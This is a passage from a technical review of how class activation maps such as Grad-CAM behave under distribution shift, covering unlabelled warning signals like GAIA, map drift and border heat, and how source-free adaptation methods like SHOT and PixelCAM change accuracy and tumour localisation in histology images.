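The last step matters because a shift usually increases the share of wrong predictions. Suppose maps beat random ones by 0.20 for correct predictions and by 0.10 for wrong ones, on both source and target images. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the overall margin drops from 0.19 to 0.16, even though the margins for correct and wrong predictions haven't changed. A few hundred labelled target images would be enough for a rough split. Without labels, we can instead group the images by starting lead and compare source and target images within each group. This also removes much of the distortion from softmax.

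Each image needs 264 runs of the classifier, one for each combination of four removal levels, three fillings and 22 maps (the real one, 20 shuffled and one centred). For 500 images that makes 132,000 runs, which is far less computation than ROAR needs to retrain a network for every method and removal level.

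## Spotting unreliable maps without target labels

The removal protocol is affordable for a study but slow for a system that has to produce a map for every X-ray it receives. A cheaper signal could pick out the images whose maps deserve suspicion. Several such signals need no labels or masks, though none of them measures faithfulness directly:

| Signal | What it compares | What a warning can establish |
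|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The logit with a rival's or a threshold | The prediction is more likely to be wrong |
| Abnormal gradients | The image's gradients with those typical of source images | The image is unlike the source data |
| Distance from a reference map | One map with the average source map | The evidence is in an unusual place |
| Map drift | The maps of an image and an altered copy | The map is sensitive to that alteration |
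| A shift in many maps | A batch of target maps with a batch of source maps | The model behaves differently on the batch |

Uncertainty activation maps don't need a row of their own, because they spread a whole-image uncertainty score over the image's regions.

### How GAIA scores an image

In *GAIA*, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that gradient-based heatmaps look sensible on familiar images but messy on images of classes absent from the network's training data. They used two peculiarities of the gradients to score whether an image is out-of-distribution, which here means only that it belongs to a new class.

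The simpler score, GAIA-Z, counts zeros. Many of the gradients of the predicted class's logit are exactly zero for a source image, and far fewer are for an out-of-distribution one. For each channel k in the chosen layers, GAIA-Z computes d(k), the share of cells with a non-zero gradient, and combines the shares:

score = √(Σₖ d(k)²)

Suppose a layer has two channels of four cells each. If a source image has non-zero gradients in one cell of the first channel and two of the second, the fractions are 0.25 and 0.5, and the image's score is √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56. An unfamiliar image with three and four non-zero cells scores 1.25. Squaring gives more influence to channels with large fractions, and it worked better than simple addition in Chen and colleagues' tests.

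GAIA-A uses the channel averages that Grad-CAM takes as weights. These averages include more extreme values for out-of-distribution images. GAIA-A computes them in two parts. The inner part measures how strongly each channel in an earlier layer affects the last feature maps, and the output part measures how strongly those maps affect the sum of all the classes' log-probabilities. GAIA-A divides the size of the inner part by the square root of the size of the output part, then combines the channels as GAIA-Z does.

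Chen and colleagues report FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of source images. Lower is better. They averaged it over four or five sets of unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, scenes and textures:

| Source data and network | Best earlier method compared | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 26.4% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
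| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 74.5% | 29.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 66.1% | 38.6% | 36.3% |
| ImageNet, 101-layer ResNet | 32.2% | 52.9% | 37.4% |

According to the abstract, GAIA reduces FPR95 "by 23.10% on CIFAR10 and by 45.41% on CIFAR100". These are percentage-point drops, from 26.36% to 3.26% and from 74.51% to 29.10%, or relative reductions of 88% and 61%.

GAIA's strong results on small images don't carry over to ImageNet, where an earlier method, ASH, beat both versions of GAIA. Chen and colleagues object that ASH needs careful tuning and GAIA needs none. GAIA-Z also struggles when the unfamiliar images resemble the source data. With the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it failed to flag 87% of crops from TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, while a plain softmax probability missed 77%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA also does worse on vision transformers.

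### From abnormal gradients to a bad map

A high GAIA score may seem to warn that the map is unreliable, since both come from the same kind of gradients. Chen and colleagues encourage this reading by describing explanations of out-of-distribution images as "messy and unreliable". They prove that an activation has zero importance if its gradient is zero throughout, and reason that a shortage of zero gradients means the map gives importance to too many things.

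The proof doesn't support that last step. It shows that zero gradients imply zero importance, but not whether an image with few zero gradients has many important cells. A network that has never seen a fox may respond weakly to fur, leaves and shadows all over the photograph, and a messy map would then accurately show the scattered evidence the network used.

The proof also does not cover the zeros that GAIA counts, because it assumes that the gradient is zero at every value of the activation, while GAIA measures it at only one. Suppose a logit equals A − ReLU(A − 3), so that it rises with A until A reaches 3 and then stays flat. At A = 5 the gradient is zero and GAIA would count it, even though setting A to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 0.

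In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, the abnormality also can't come from the logit's gradients at the last feature maps, which are the same for every image. GAIA-Z would find non-zero gradients at 100% of the cells there, unless a learned weight were exactly zero. Anything unusual has to arise elsewhere:

- **In earlier layers.** ReLU passes back a zero gradient wherever it has switched a unit off. Fewer zeros therefore suggest that the image has switched on more units in later layers.
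- **In the probabilities.** GAIA-A differentiates log-probabilities, whose gradients do vary between images.

The *GAIA* supplement contains the formula for the second case. With C classes, and apart from a constant, the output part for channel k is:

Σ_c (1 − C × p(c)) × w(k, c)

The weights w are fixed, so only the probabilities can change the output part. If ten classes have a probability of 10% each, every bracket is zero. If one class has 91% and the others 1% each, the brackets are −8.1 for the most likely class and 0.9 for the rest. The output part therefore measures confidence, and dividing by it raises the score of images the network is unsure about. The inner part has no class term, because it concerns the total activation of the last feature maps. A high GAIA-A score could therefore mean that the network has low confidence, that its earlier layers are responding unusually, or both,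 and neither shows that the "dog" map misrepresents the evidence for "dog".

An ablation on ImageNet supports this. When Chen and colleagues used only the predicted class's averaged gradients, the version closest to Grad-CAM's weights, FPR95 was 71.0%, compared with 77.0% for the softmax probability alone and 37.4% for the full GAIA-A. Most of the detection ability came from the parts that Grad-CAM doesn't use.

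Other researchers have questioned whether gradients are what makes this kind of detector work. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, analysed earlier gradient-based detectors and built a better detector that doesn't use gradients. *GradPCA* (2025) groups GAIA with methods that assume unfamiliar inputs trigger distinct or unstable responses, rather than with methods that model what source data look like. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, rely on a similar assumption. They found that the gradient directions that strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent around a source image but conflict around an unfamiliar one.

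The assumption is weakest for shifts that keep the classes the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Splitting & Integrating* that non-zero gradients don't clearly separate unfamiliar images from source images with random perturbations. If so, a little sensor noise could trigger a warning about a good map. Their alternative hardly changes the detection results, though. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is 29.05% and GAIA-Z's is 29.10%, while GAIA-Z's figure varied by about 3.4 points between networks trained from different random starting points.

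Chen and colleagues tested how well GAIA detects unfamiliar images, but did not test whether images with higher scores have less faithful maps. One could easily test this by computing the GAIA score and the map's margin over shuffled maps in a removal test for a few hundred target images. One would then check whether the margin shrinks as the score rises among images with similar starting leads.

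### Comparing a map with reference maps

Another approach is to compare new maps with what a network's maps normally look like. Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for scans of a joint at the base of the skull that fuses as people grow up. They averaged a reference network's Grad-CAM maps over its training scans. They compared each new map with this average using seven measures, including IoU, SSIM and correlation, and gave the results to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

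The forest separated 274 "acceptable" maps from 312 "not acceptable" ones with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing the larger group. But "acceptable" meant only that the network had trained on similar data. The unacceptable maps came from mismatched networks, such as one trained on X-rays of patients with misaligned jaws. The forest can therefore help catch someone loading the wrong model, a real hazard in a clinic, but it hasn't learned to recognize an unfaithful map from the right model. Unless the cross-validation kept each network's maps in the same fold, it may also have learned features specific to a few networks.

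Milani and colleagues marked the pixels above each map's median, so a mask covers up to half the image. Two unrelated masks that each cover half will share about a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters, for a similarity score (IoU) of 0.33. The matching networks averaged 0.46, while the mismatched ones averaged 0.32, which is about what chance would produce and not evidence of partial agreement.

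Individual maps varied so much that no single measure could show whether a given map was reliable. The correlation with the reference averaged 0.40 for matching networks (range −0.77 to 0.94) and −0.02 for mismatched ones (range −0.79 to 0.81).

When Milani and colleagues compared activations in the first convolutional layer instead of maps, accuracy rose to 99.4%. This version probably detects differences in edges and textures, without using the evidence for a class. It's the better choice for catching a mismatch, and it shows that a mismatch detector can work without explanations.

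An average map is also useful only if the images are aligned. Experts had cropped the skull scans to the same region, so the joint was always in about the same place. In wildlife photographs the animal can be anywhere, so the average map would be blurry, and a correct map of a coyote at the edge of the frame would count as abnormal. If the network relied on a hospital's marker throughout training, the average map would highlight the marker, and new maps that made the same mistake would count as normal.

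### Drift between an image and its altered copy

Comparing the maps for an image and an altered copy of it avoids the alignment problem. If a slight blur or change in brightness changes the map a lot, the map isn't a stable guide to that image. Both maps should be computed for the class predicted for the original, and the alteration should not move any objects.

Real target images have no clean originals, so to use this comparison one can either imitate the expected shift on source images or alter each target image a little further, and then measure how far the maps move. In either case, applying the same alteration to a few hundred source images gives a normal range. A sensible warning limit is the drift that only 5% of source images exceed.

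The logits help to interpret a warning, but they can't show whether it is correct. If the four cells of a raw map change from 4, 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 4, 0 and 0, the average stays at 1.25, so the logit doesn't change. Both maps may still be right if the network reached the same score from activations in a different place.

Drift can also look informative just because drift and errors both increase with the severity of corruption. Heavy fog moves maps and causes mistakes, so the two will correlate across mild and severe fog even if drift can't identify which foggy images the network gets wrong. Studies of map drift therefore need to control for severity, as *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) does for hidden features, the activations inside a network. It passes each clean image and its corrupted copy through the same frozen model, measures drift in 75 corruption conditions, and tests whether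 drift still tracks error after controlling for severity.

A map that doesn't move can also be misleading. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which every training image of an automobile had a small white marker in its top-left corner and no image of a cat did. The trained network's Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner on 100% of test images with the marker and 92% of those without it. The textbook attributes this to the network still relying on the marker internally, and an empty corner may well count as evidence for "cat". A drift check based on the peak would have found almost no change, even though the marker was gone.

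Comparing maps of different images requires more care, because a dog on the left of one photograph and a dog on the right of another should produce maps that barely overlap. Suppose each map highlights a fifth of its image. If the highlighted areas are unrelated, they share 4% of the image on average and together cover 36%, so their IoU is about 0.11. An average IoU of 0.10 between source and target maps therefore may not indicate drift. The useful baseline is the average IoU between pairs of source images from the same predicted class. If that is also 0.10, there is no sign of drift, but a baseline of 0.40 would suggest that something has changed.

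*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a more systematic version of this baseline. The method trains a second classifier to tell explanations of the training data from explanations of new data, and measures shift by that classifier's AUC. For class activation maps, the input could be the 49 raw values of each map. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out maps means the second classifier can't tell the two sets apart.

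A high AUC shows that the model behaves differently on the new data as a whole. It doesn't show which maps are bad, or whether any are. A change in class frequencies can also raise the AUC, so it's better to run the test separately for each predicted class.

### Heat in the wrong place

The most intuitive warning sign is a map that highlights the wrong part of the image. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) tested one version of this sign, using networks trained on one of three collections of rice-leaf photographs and evaluated on another. Average macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was 0.72 within a collection and 0.44 across collections. If the networks were failing because they relied on the background, the maps for wrong predictions might show more heat near the image border.

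Paul drew Grad-CAM maps for six correct and six wrong cross-dataset predictions and measured the heat within 15% of the edge, with 1 as the value for a uniform map. The average was 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for wrong ones, contrary to the hypothesis that wrong predictions have more heat near the edge. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.462). The reported U = 12 should give a p-value nearer 0.39 if there were no ties, but neither p-value is close to significance.

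Paul concludes that Grad-CAM is not a reliable diagnostic at practical sample sizes, and considers the reversed direction a more basic problem than the small sample. Twelve images are too few to support either point. The standard deviations were 0.209 and 0.311, so a 95% interval for the true difference in border heat runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.5. Wrong predictions could therefore have substantially more border heat than correct ones, the same amount, or much less.

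Even the direction of the difference is weak evidence. If wrong predictions really had 0.11 more border heat on average, a sample of six correct and six wrong predictions would still show less border heat in the wrong ones about a quarter of the time. Paul would need roughly 95 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The border is also a poor stand-in for the background, because a leaf can reach the edge of a photograph and background can appear in the middle. Paul tested the hypothesis more directly by using a segmentation tool to remove everything except the leaf, then retraining. This raised cross-dataset macro-F1 by an average of 0.066 over 36 comparisons (p = 0.062), which is suggestive evidence that the background matters, even though the border measure didn't detect it.

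*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports a much larger test with a clearer negative result. It examined whether a map's concentration on the chest helps identify false detections once the network's confidence is known. It measured confidence as the distance between the logit and the threshold for reporting a finding. For DenseNet-121, a correct detection had higher confidence than a false one 65% of the time at NIH, 61% at CheXpert and 69% in Vietnam. Map concentration did worse at all three sites, and no better than chance at the two in the US.

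The researchers then fitted an error detector at NIH using confidence and the agreement between predictions for each X-ray and its mirror image. Adding map concentration barely changed the detector's AUC at NIH and lowered it by 0.023 in Vietnam. After accounting for the other two signals, concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Vietnam concentrated maps were more often right.

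In Vietnam, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's detections were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by map concentration raised the false share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Map concentration contained information about findings that the network failed to report. In Vietnam, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correctly dismissed ones 78% of the time. But most of the missed findings had real evidence that fell just below the threshold, and the logit already identified most of them.

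These results concern wrong predictions, which can have perfectly faithful maps. They still matter to anyone who hoped to use heatmaps to detect wrong predictions, because confidence detected them better and takes less compute.

### What to do after a warning

If an image probably belongs to a new class, withholding the map is safer than showing a vivid "dog" map for a fox, and a person should review the prediction too. The share of maps withheld unnecessarily depends on how common such images are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images come from new classes, and a detector performs as GAIA-Z did on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would catch about 35 of the 50 but also withhold the maps of about 48 familiar images, more than half of all the maps withheld.

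When the top two classes are nearly tied, the user should see both maps, their probabilities and the difference map. The same display also suits an image whose predicted class changes after a slight blur, but it doesn't help with images from new classes.

**Annotate a small sample.** If warnings become common across a batch, labels are worth paying for. The number needed to estimate a pointing-game hit rate p within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is:

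n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

The number of annotated findings needed is largest when the hit rate p is 0.5. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 findings, and a margin of 5 points requires 384. The formula assumes independent findings, but several findings from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. For the 520 findings in the chest X-ray study, with a hit rate of 57.5%, the formula gives a margin of 4.2 points, while resampling by patient gave about 4.5.

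To test whether a warning is useful, it's better to annotate about 100 random images that triggered it and 100 that didn't, because annotating only the first group would show how good those maps are but not whether they're worse than the rest. If the hit rate is 40% with the warning and 60% without it, the 20-point difference has a margin of about 14 points, so the warning probably identifies worse-placed maps. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require nearly 400 images in each group. Hit rates measure plausibility, so checking faithfulness still requires a removal test on the same images, which needs no further annotation.

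The new labels should probably be used first to check the classifier's thresholds. With a threshold chosen at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at CheXpert, although its AUC there was still 0.83. Resetting the edema threshold could recover many of the missed cases without retraining the network. The chest X-ray study recommends using labelled cases to check thresholds and confidence scores before using them for map-based checks.

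## Adapting the model and checking what happens to its maps

Resetting a threshold changes which scores count as a detection, but the network's features, and therefore its maps, stay the same. If the features no longer separate the classes, the model needs retraining on target images. CADA does this using labelled source images as well, but a hospital often can't share the images used to train its model. Source-free adaptation requires only the trained model and unlabelled target images. This adaptation changes the activations that a class activation map adds up, so the same image can have very different maps before and after it.

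### How SHOT adapts a model without labels

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, proposed source hypothesis transfer (SHOT), which later studies often use as a baseline. SHOT freezes the network's final classifier layer and retrains the layers before it. Liang and colleagues reasoned that if target features resembled source features, the frozen layer would give confident predictions spread over all the classes. SHOT therefore trains the network to produce such predictions:

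loss = average of H(p) − H(average of p) + β × cross-entropy with pseudo-labels

Here p is the set of class probabilities for one image and H is the entropy. The first term falls as individual predictions become more confident. The second falls as the average prediction becomes more even across classes, which stops the network from putting every image in the same class. On Office-Home, the first term alone lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the second raised it to 70.5%, and adding the pseudo-labels raised it to 71.8%.

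A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. SHOT tries to improve on the raw predictions by comparing target images with each other. For each class, it averages the features of all the images, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that class. It then gives each image the label of the class with the closest average, recalculates the averages and assigns the labels once more.

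Liang and colleagues describe an image of class 2 to which the model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% for classes 1 to 5, so it wrongly predicts class 1. Minimizing entropy makes this worse because it initially raises the logit for class 1 about three times as fast as the logit for class 2. The pseudo-label pushes the prediction toward class 2 if the image's features are closest to that class's average, but reinforces the mistake if they are closest to the average for class 1.

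SHOT raised average accuracy per class from 46.6% to 82.9% on VisDA-C, where the source images are computer renderings of 12 kinds of object and the target images are photographs. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 58.2% for trucks but fell from 67.6% to 57.3% for cars, perhaps because SHOT gave some cars the pseudo-label "truck".

### What a wrong pseudo-label does to the map

A wrong pseudo-label changes the features behind the map, as the gradient shows. Take two classes and a network with average pooling and one linear layer. One training step on an image pushes the activation of channel k, at every cell, in proportion to:

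p(rival) × (w(k, pseudo-label) − w(k, rival)) / n

The push strengthens channels that favor the pseudo-label and weakens channels that favor the other class. In the earlier two-channel example, the target image belonged to class a, but the network gave b a probability of 51%. Training on the pseudo-label b pushes the object channel by 0.49 × (0.2 − 1) / 4 = −0.10 and the background channel by 0.49 × (0.9 − 0.5) / 4 = +0.05. Repeated steps make the object dimmer and the background brighter in the maps for both classes. These maps would be faithful, because the network has come to rely more on the background.

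Training also changes the features most when the competing class has a high probability, so among images with wrong pseudo-labels, those the model is least certain about have the largest effect.

Correct pseudo-labels don't guarantee a good map either. The loss gradient is the same at every cell, because a pseudo-label gives a class but no location. Maps with cells of 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same average, so they give the same logit and loss, though only the first locates anything. Adaptation can therefore improve accuracy while the evidence spreads across the image. The same is true of ordinary training with labels, which also rewards only the right class.

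In a network whose pooling layer feeds directly into the classifier, freezing the last layer keeps the channel weights fixed, so any change in a class's map must come from the activations. Liang and colleagues' networks have an extra trainable layer between the pooling and the classifier, so the effective channel weights change too.

### Better diagnoses with worse maps

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Models for Histology* (Guichemerre, Belharbi et al., 2024) reports both accuracy and localization after adaptation. The source dataset was GlaS, which has 165 images of colon tissue labelled benign or malignant, 67 of them for training. The target dataset was CAMELYON16, with nearly 49,000 image patches of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, labelled by whether they contain metastases. The target images therefore come from a different organ and are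 stained differently, and the dataset is much larger and harder.

They tested three kinds of map: Grad-CAM++, DeepMIL (which uses the attention weights a classifier gives to parts of the image), and TS-CAM (a transformer method). Each cell below shows accuracy followed by PxAP, the area under the pixel precision-recall curve.

| Map | Source model | SHOT, best accuracy | SHOT, best localization |
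|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 52.4% / 39.7 | 65.5% / 18.8 | 50.5% / 47.1 |
| DeepMIL | 55.2% / 29.0 | 67.5% / 25.3 | 51.3% / 45.6 |
| TS-CAM | 50.7% / 15.0 | 58.6% / 32.7 | 48.3% / 32.7 |

The last two columns come from different checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. With Grad-CAM++, the most accurate checkpoint gained 13 points of accuracy while PxAP fell by more than half. The test images were the same before and after adaptation, so a change in tumor size can't explain the drop in PxAP. TS-CAM improved on both measures, although its identical PxAP at two checkpoints could be a copying error.

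Another table in the study shows how bad the Grad-CAM++ map was, although its headings for false positives and true negatives appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected, the map from the most accurate checkpoint marked 0.7% of tumor pixels and 0.8% of all other pixels, so at that threshold it contained no useful information about where the tumor was.

The map may still be faithful despite the drop in PxAP. The adapted network may recognize metastases partly from the surrounding tissue, or its evidence may have spread out as in the four-cell example. Replacing the tumor with healthy tissue and recomputing the logits would help distinguish these possibilities from an unfaithful map.

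Choosing the checkpoint by localization gives a PxAP of 47.1, higher than at the start, but an accuracy of 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve with two equally common classes. A map that outlines tumors well is of little use as an explanation if the classifier behind it can't tell tumor from healthy tissue. Choosing by localization also required six target images per class with complete masks, and choosing by accuracy required labelled target images, so neither is possible for someone who has only unlabelled images.

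Adaptation can improve localization without lowering accuracy. In the opposite direction, from CAMELYON16 to GlaS, the team tried SFDA-DE, which uses the classifier's weights and the more reliable target images to simulate source features. When adaptation started from a source model chosen for accuracy, the SFDA-DE checkpoint with the best localization had a Grad-CAM++ PxAP of 70.0, up from 56.1, and an accuracy of 82.5%, up from 75.0%. The accuracy gain is only six images out of 80. With SHOT, the choice was harsher, between 97.5% accuracy with a PxAP of 51.3 and 60.0% accuracy with a PxAP of 68.5.

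### A map from a separate pixel classifier

*PixelCAM* (Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve classification and localization by training them together. Its network has two heads that share features. One classifies the whole image, and the other classifies each location as foreground or background. The map consists of the second head's foreground probabilities. These play no part in the image's predicted class, so despite the method's name, the map is not a class activation map in the sense used so far.

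On a ResNet-50, the pixel head has 4,098 parameters, compared with more than 23.5 million in the rest of the network. It learns from the maps of an ordinary classifier trained beforehand on the same images. Each training step randomly samples some bright locations in that classifier's map as foreground examples and some dark ones as background examples. The training loss is the image classification loss plus a weighted pixel classification loss.

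PixelCAM improves localization on data like its training data. On CAMELYON16, it raised the PxAP of one method, LayerCAM, from 33.2 to 66.2. Its results under distribution shift are weaker than the paper suggests by calling it robust. When models trained on CAMELYON16 were tested on GlaS, PixelCAM raised PxAP for all four methods, by 3.3 to 7.7 points. In the other direction, PxAP rose for two methods and fell for two.

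Because the heads are separate, adaptation can leave the pixel head out of date. Suppose the class map for "cancer" is the sum of two channels, while the pixel head uses only channel 1 and computes its foreground score as that activation minus 2. In this invented example, adaptation moves the evidence for cancer from channel 1 to channel 2:

| | Tumor, before | Healthy, before | Tumor, after | Healthy, after |
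|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Class map for "cancer" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Foreground probability | 88% | 12% | 12% | 27% |

The classifier still bases its diagnosis on the tumor, and a class activation map would show this, but the PixelCAM map now ranks healthy tissue above the tumor. The pixel head can also outline the tumor correctly while the classifier relies on something else. In both cases, PxAP measures how well the pixel head locates the tumor, not which evidence the classifier uses for its diagnosis.

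### Forgetting the uncertain predictions

Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, start from a common failure. A model under a strong shift often puts most target images in one class, and pseudo-labels then reinforce the imbalance. Their method, selective prediction forgetting, repeats these steps every few epochs:

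1. Find the classes that receive more than an equal share of the predictions. With two classes, that means more than half.
2. Put the most uncertain images in those classes, such as the top 5% or 15% by entropy, into a "forget" set, and all other images into a "retain" set.
3. Train the network to keep its predictions for the retain set and to lower the probability of its current prediction for the forget set.

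The forget loss for an image is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, 1 − p is the other class's probability, so forgetting a prediction means training on the opposite label. This helps if most of the uncertain predictions are wrong and hurts if most are right.

The method also uses a pixel loss from PixelCAM. The team adapted models from GlaS to six targets: CAMELYON16 and the five medical centers in the related CAMELYON17 dataset. The table shows average accuracy and PxAP. SAT is another transformer method.

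| Map | Source model | SHOT | Selective forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCAM | 49.3% / 36.9 | 69.4% / 16.6 | 67.1% / 44.1 |
| DeepMIL | 49.8% / 20.7 | 69.5% / 19.5 | 73.4% / 40.7 |
| SAT | 52.1% / 21.3 | 64.8% / 22.4 | 69.2% / 30.3 |

With PixelCAM, SHOT was slightly more accurate on average, but selective forgetting had a far better PxAP. These averages include some failures. At one center, selective forgetting lowered PixelCAM's accuracy from 58.7% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The team chose settings and checkpoints for all the methods using labelled target images, including ten with masks at each center. The center where accuracy fell to 41.3% had only 38 labelled images for choosing by accuracy, so the choice there may have been unlucky.

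In the reverse direction, from the five breast cancer centers to GlaS, selective forgetting had higher average accuracy than SHOT (60.3% against 52.8%) but slightly lower PxAP (58.3 against 60.3). Its localization advantage therefore doesn't hold for every shift.

### Do correct predictions repair the map?

Guichemerre and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias in a model's predictions directly benefits the spatial cues behind its maps. Their own ablation, on one CAMELYON17 center with PixelCAM, points the other way:

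| Training | Accuracy | PxAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 41.2% | 37.2 |
| SHOT | 71.7% | 12.1 |
| Forget loss only | 85.1% | 10.4 |
| Retain and forget losses | 84.7% | 13.1 |
| Retain, forget and pixel losses | 86.1% | 49.9 |

The retain and forget losses more than doubled accuracy, while PxAP fell to about a third of its starting value. Without the pixel loss, selective forgetting had almost the same PxAP as SHOT. Adding the pixel loss raised PxAP by 37 points and accuracy by only 1.4. In this experiment, correcting the predictions did not repair the map until the pixel head was also trained.

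Correct predictions can still help indirectly, because the pixel loss takes its foreground and background examples from the frozen source model's map for the class the adapted model currently predicts. When that prediction is correct, the examples come from the map for the right class. But this training also makes the adapted model's map partly reproduce the source model's map, so the adapted map can help locate tumors without showing how the adapted classifier reached its diagnosis.

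The results at another center suggest that PixelCAM's map collapsed at least partly because the pixel head had gone stale. These are the PxAP scores:

| Map | Source model | Without pixel loss | With pixel loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCAM | 43.1 | 15.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepMIL | 18.1 | 21.8 | 37.7 |
| SAT | 21.0 | 29.2 | 27.8 |

The attention in DeepMIL and SAT helps produce the image's prediction, so training on predictions also trains their maps. Without the pixel loss, those maps improved a little, while PixelCAM's maps lost most of their value. SHOT's averages over six targets also show a large drop for PixelCAM and almost no change for DeepMIL and SAT.

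A stale head can't explain everything, because in the 2024 study SHOT also halved the PxAP of Grad-CAM++, which takes its weights from the image classifier itself. In that case, the evidence must have moved or spread, or Grad-CAM++ mapped it incorrectly.

Two quick tests would show whether an adapted PixelCAM model still has sound class evidence. The first draws an ordinary class activation map from the image head and scores it against the same masks. The second freezes the adapted features and retrains only the pixel head's 4,098 parameters on a few annotated images. If PxAP recovers, the features still contain the tumor's location and only the head needed retraining.

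### Training a model to keep its maps

The pixel loss trains a separate map, but other methods include the class activation map itself in the training loss, in the hope that a model that relies on better evidence will also handle unfamiliar images better. The three methods below all need labels, so they are better suited to preparing a model for a shift than to adapting it to unlabelled images.

**Matching clean and corrupted images.** *AR2* starts from a trained network and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. For a clean image x and a corrupted copy x′, it adds up this loss over the highest-scoring classes of both:

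mean squared difference between M(x) and M_ref(x) + α × mean squared difference between M(x′) and M_ref(x)

M is the map of the network being trained, and M_ref is the reference network's map. This stage freezes the final linear layer and alternates with ordinary training on labelled clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, AR2 had a corruption error of 54.0 (lower is better), compared with 76.4 for the original network and 64.1 for AugMix, a data augmentation method.

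That comparison favors AR2, which trains a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions and tests it on the same corruption, while AugMix uses one network for all of them. It is better to compare AR2 with its own fine-tuning stage alone. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning alone had an error of 82.0 and the full method had 30.4. The gap is surprising if the fine-tuning included corrupted images, since training on a corruption usually helps a lot with that corruption.

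It's unclear how much of AR2's gain comes from keeping the evidence in the right place. A raw class activation map averages to the logit minus the bias, so two networks with the same final layer and identical raw maps also have identical logits. AR2's loss therefore also trains the network to give a foggy image the same scores as its clear original. Comparing AR2 with a version that matches only the logits would show what matching the locations adds. AR2 also preserves the reference network's mistakes, so a classifier that relied on sand in clear photographs would learn to rely on it in fog.

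**Separating the label from a known cue.** Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other predicts a confounder, such as the background. The loss is:

label loss + λ₁ × confounder loss + λ₂ × similarity of the two Grad-CAM maps

The last term penalizes the label network for using the same parts of the image as the confounder network. Each training image needs a confounder label but no mask. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and confounder where the model is least accurate. GroupDRO also uses confounder labels and focuses training on the worst group. The eX2L figures are for the version that compares maps by their mean absolute difference.

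| Test | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.4% | 66.3% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Colored digits | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| CelebA hair color | 84.1% | 82.6% |

The 12-point gain on the hard version of Spawrious is the main result, but it comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The choice of similarity measure also matters a lot. On the same test, the five versions of eX2L ranged from 38.0% to 66.3%, and only two beat ordinary training (54.9%).

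Two networks can also have separate maps and still rely on the same cue. If snow fills the background, the confounder network can use the snow at the top of the image while the label network uses the snow at the bottom. Their maps would then barely overlap even though both use snow. In colored digits, color and shape occupy the same pixels, so it's hard to see how keeping the maps apart could explain the improvement on that data.

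**Keeping the map stable under attack.** *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. It adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss. The first penalizes differences between the original and altered images in their predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM maps. The second penalizes differences between the map and a reference mask of where the evidence should be. The third regularizes the model using mixtures of training images.

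Chen and colleagues report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. They include the reference mask because a stable map can still highlight a misleading region. This is a sensible addition, and the same concern applies to AR2, whose loss rewards stability but has no mask to correct the reference network.

### Can a trained map still serve as evidence?

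Papers often present better-looking maps as support for claims of robustness. When the training loss targets the maps directly, though, better maps show that the loss went down, and they would look much the same if the network had lowered it in some other way. *AR2* shows eight examples in which its maps stay on the object despite corruption, but it trained them to stay in place. Medina and colleagues go further and write that Grad-CAM heatmaps "confirm" that eX2L's gains come from a change in the features the model uses, although eX2L trained its maps to avoid the confounder.

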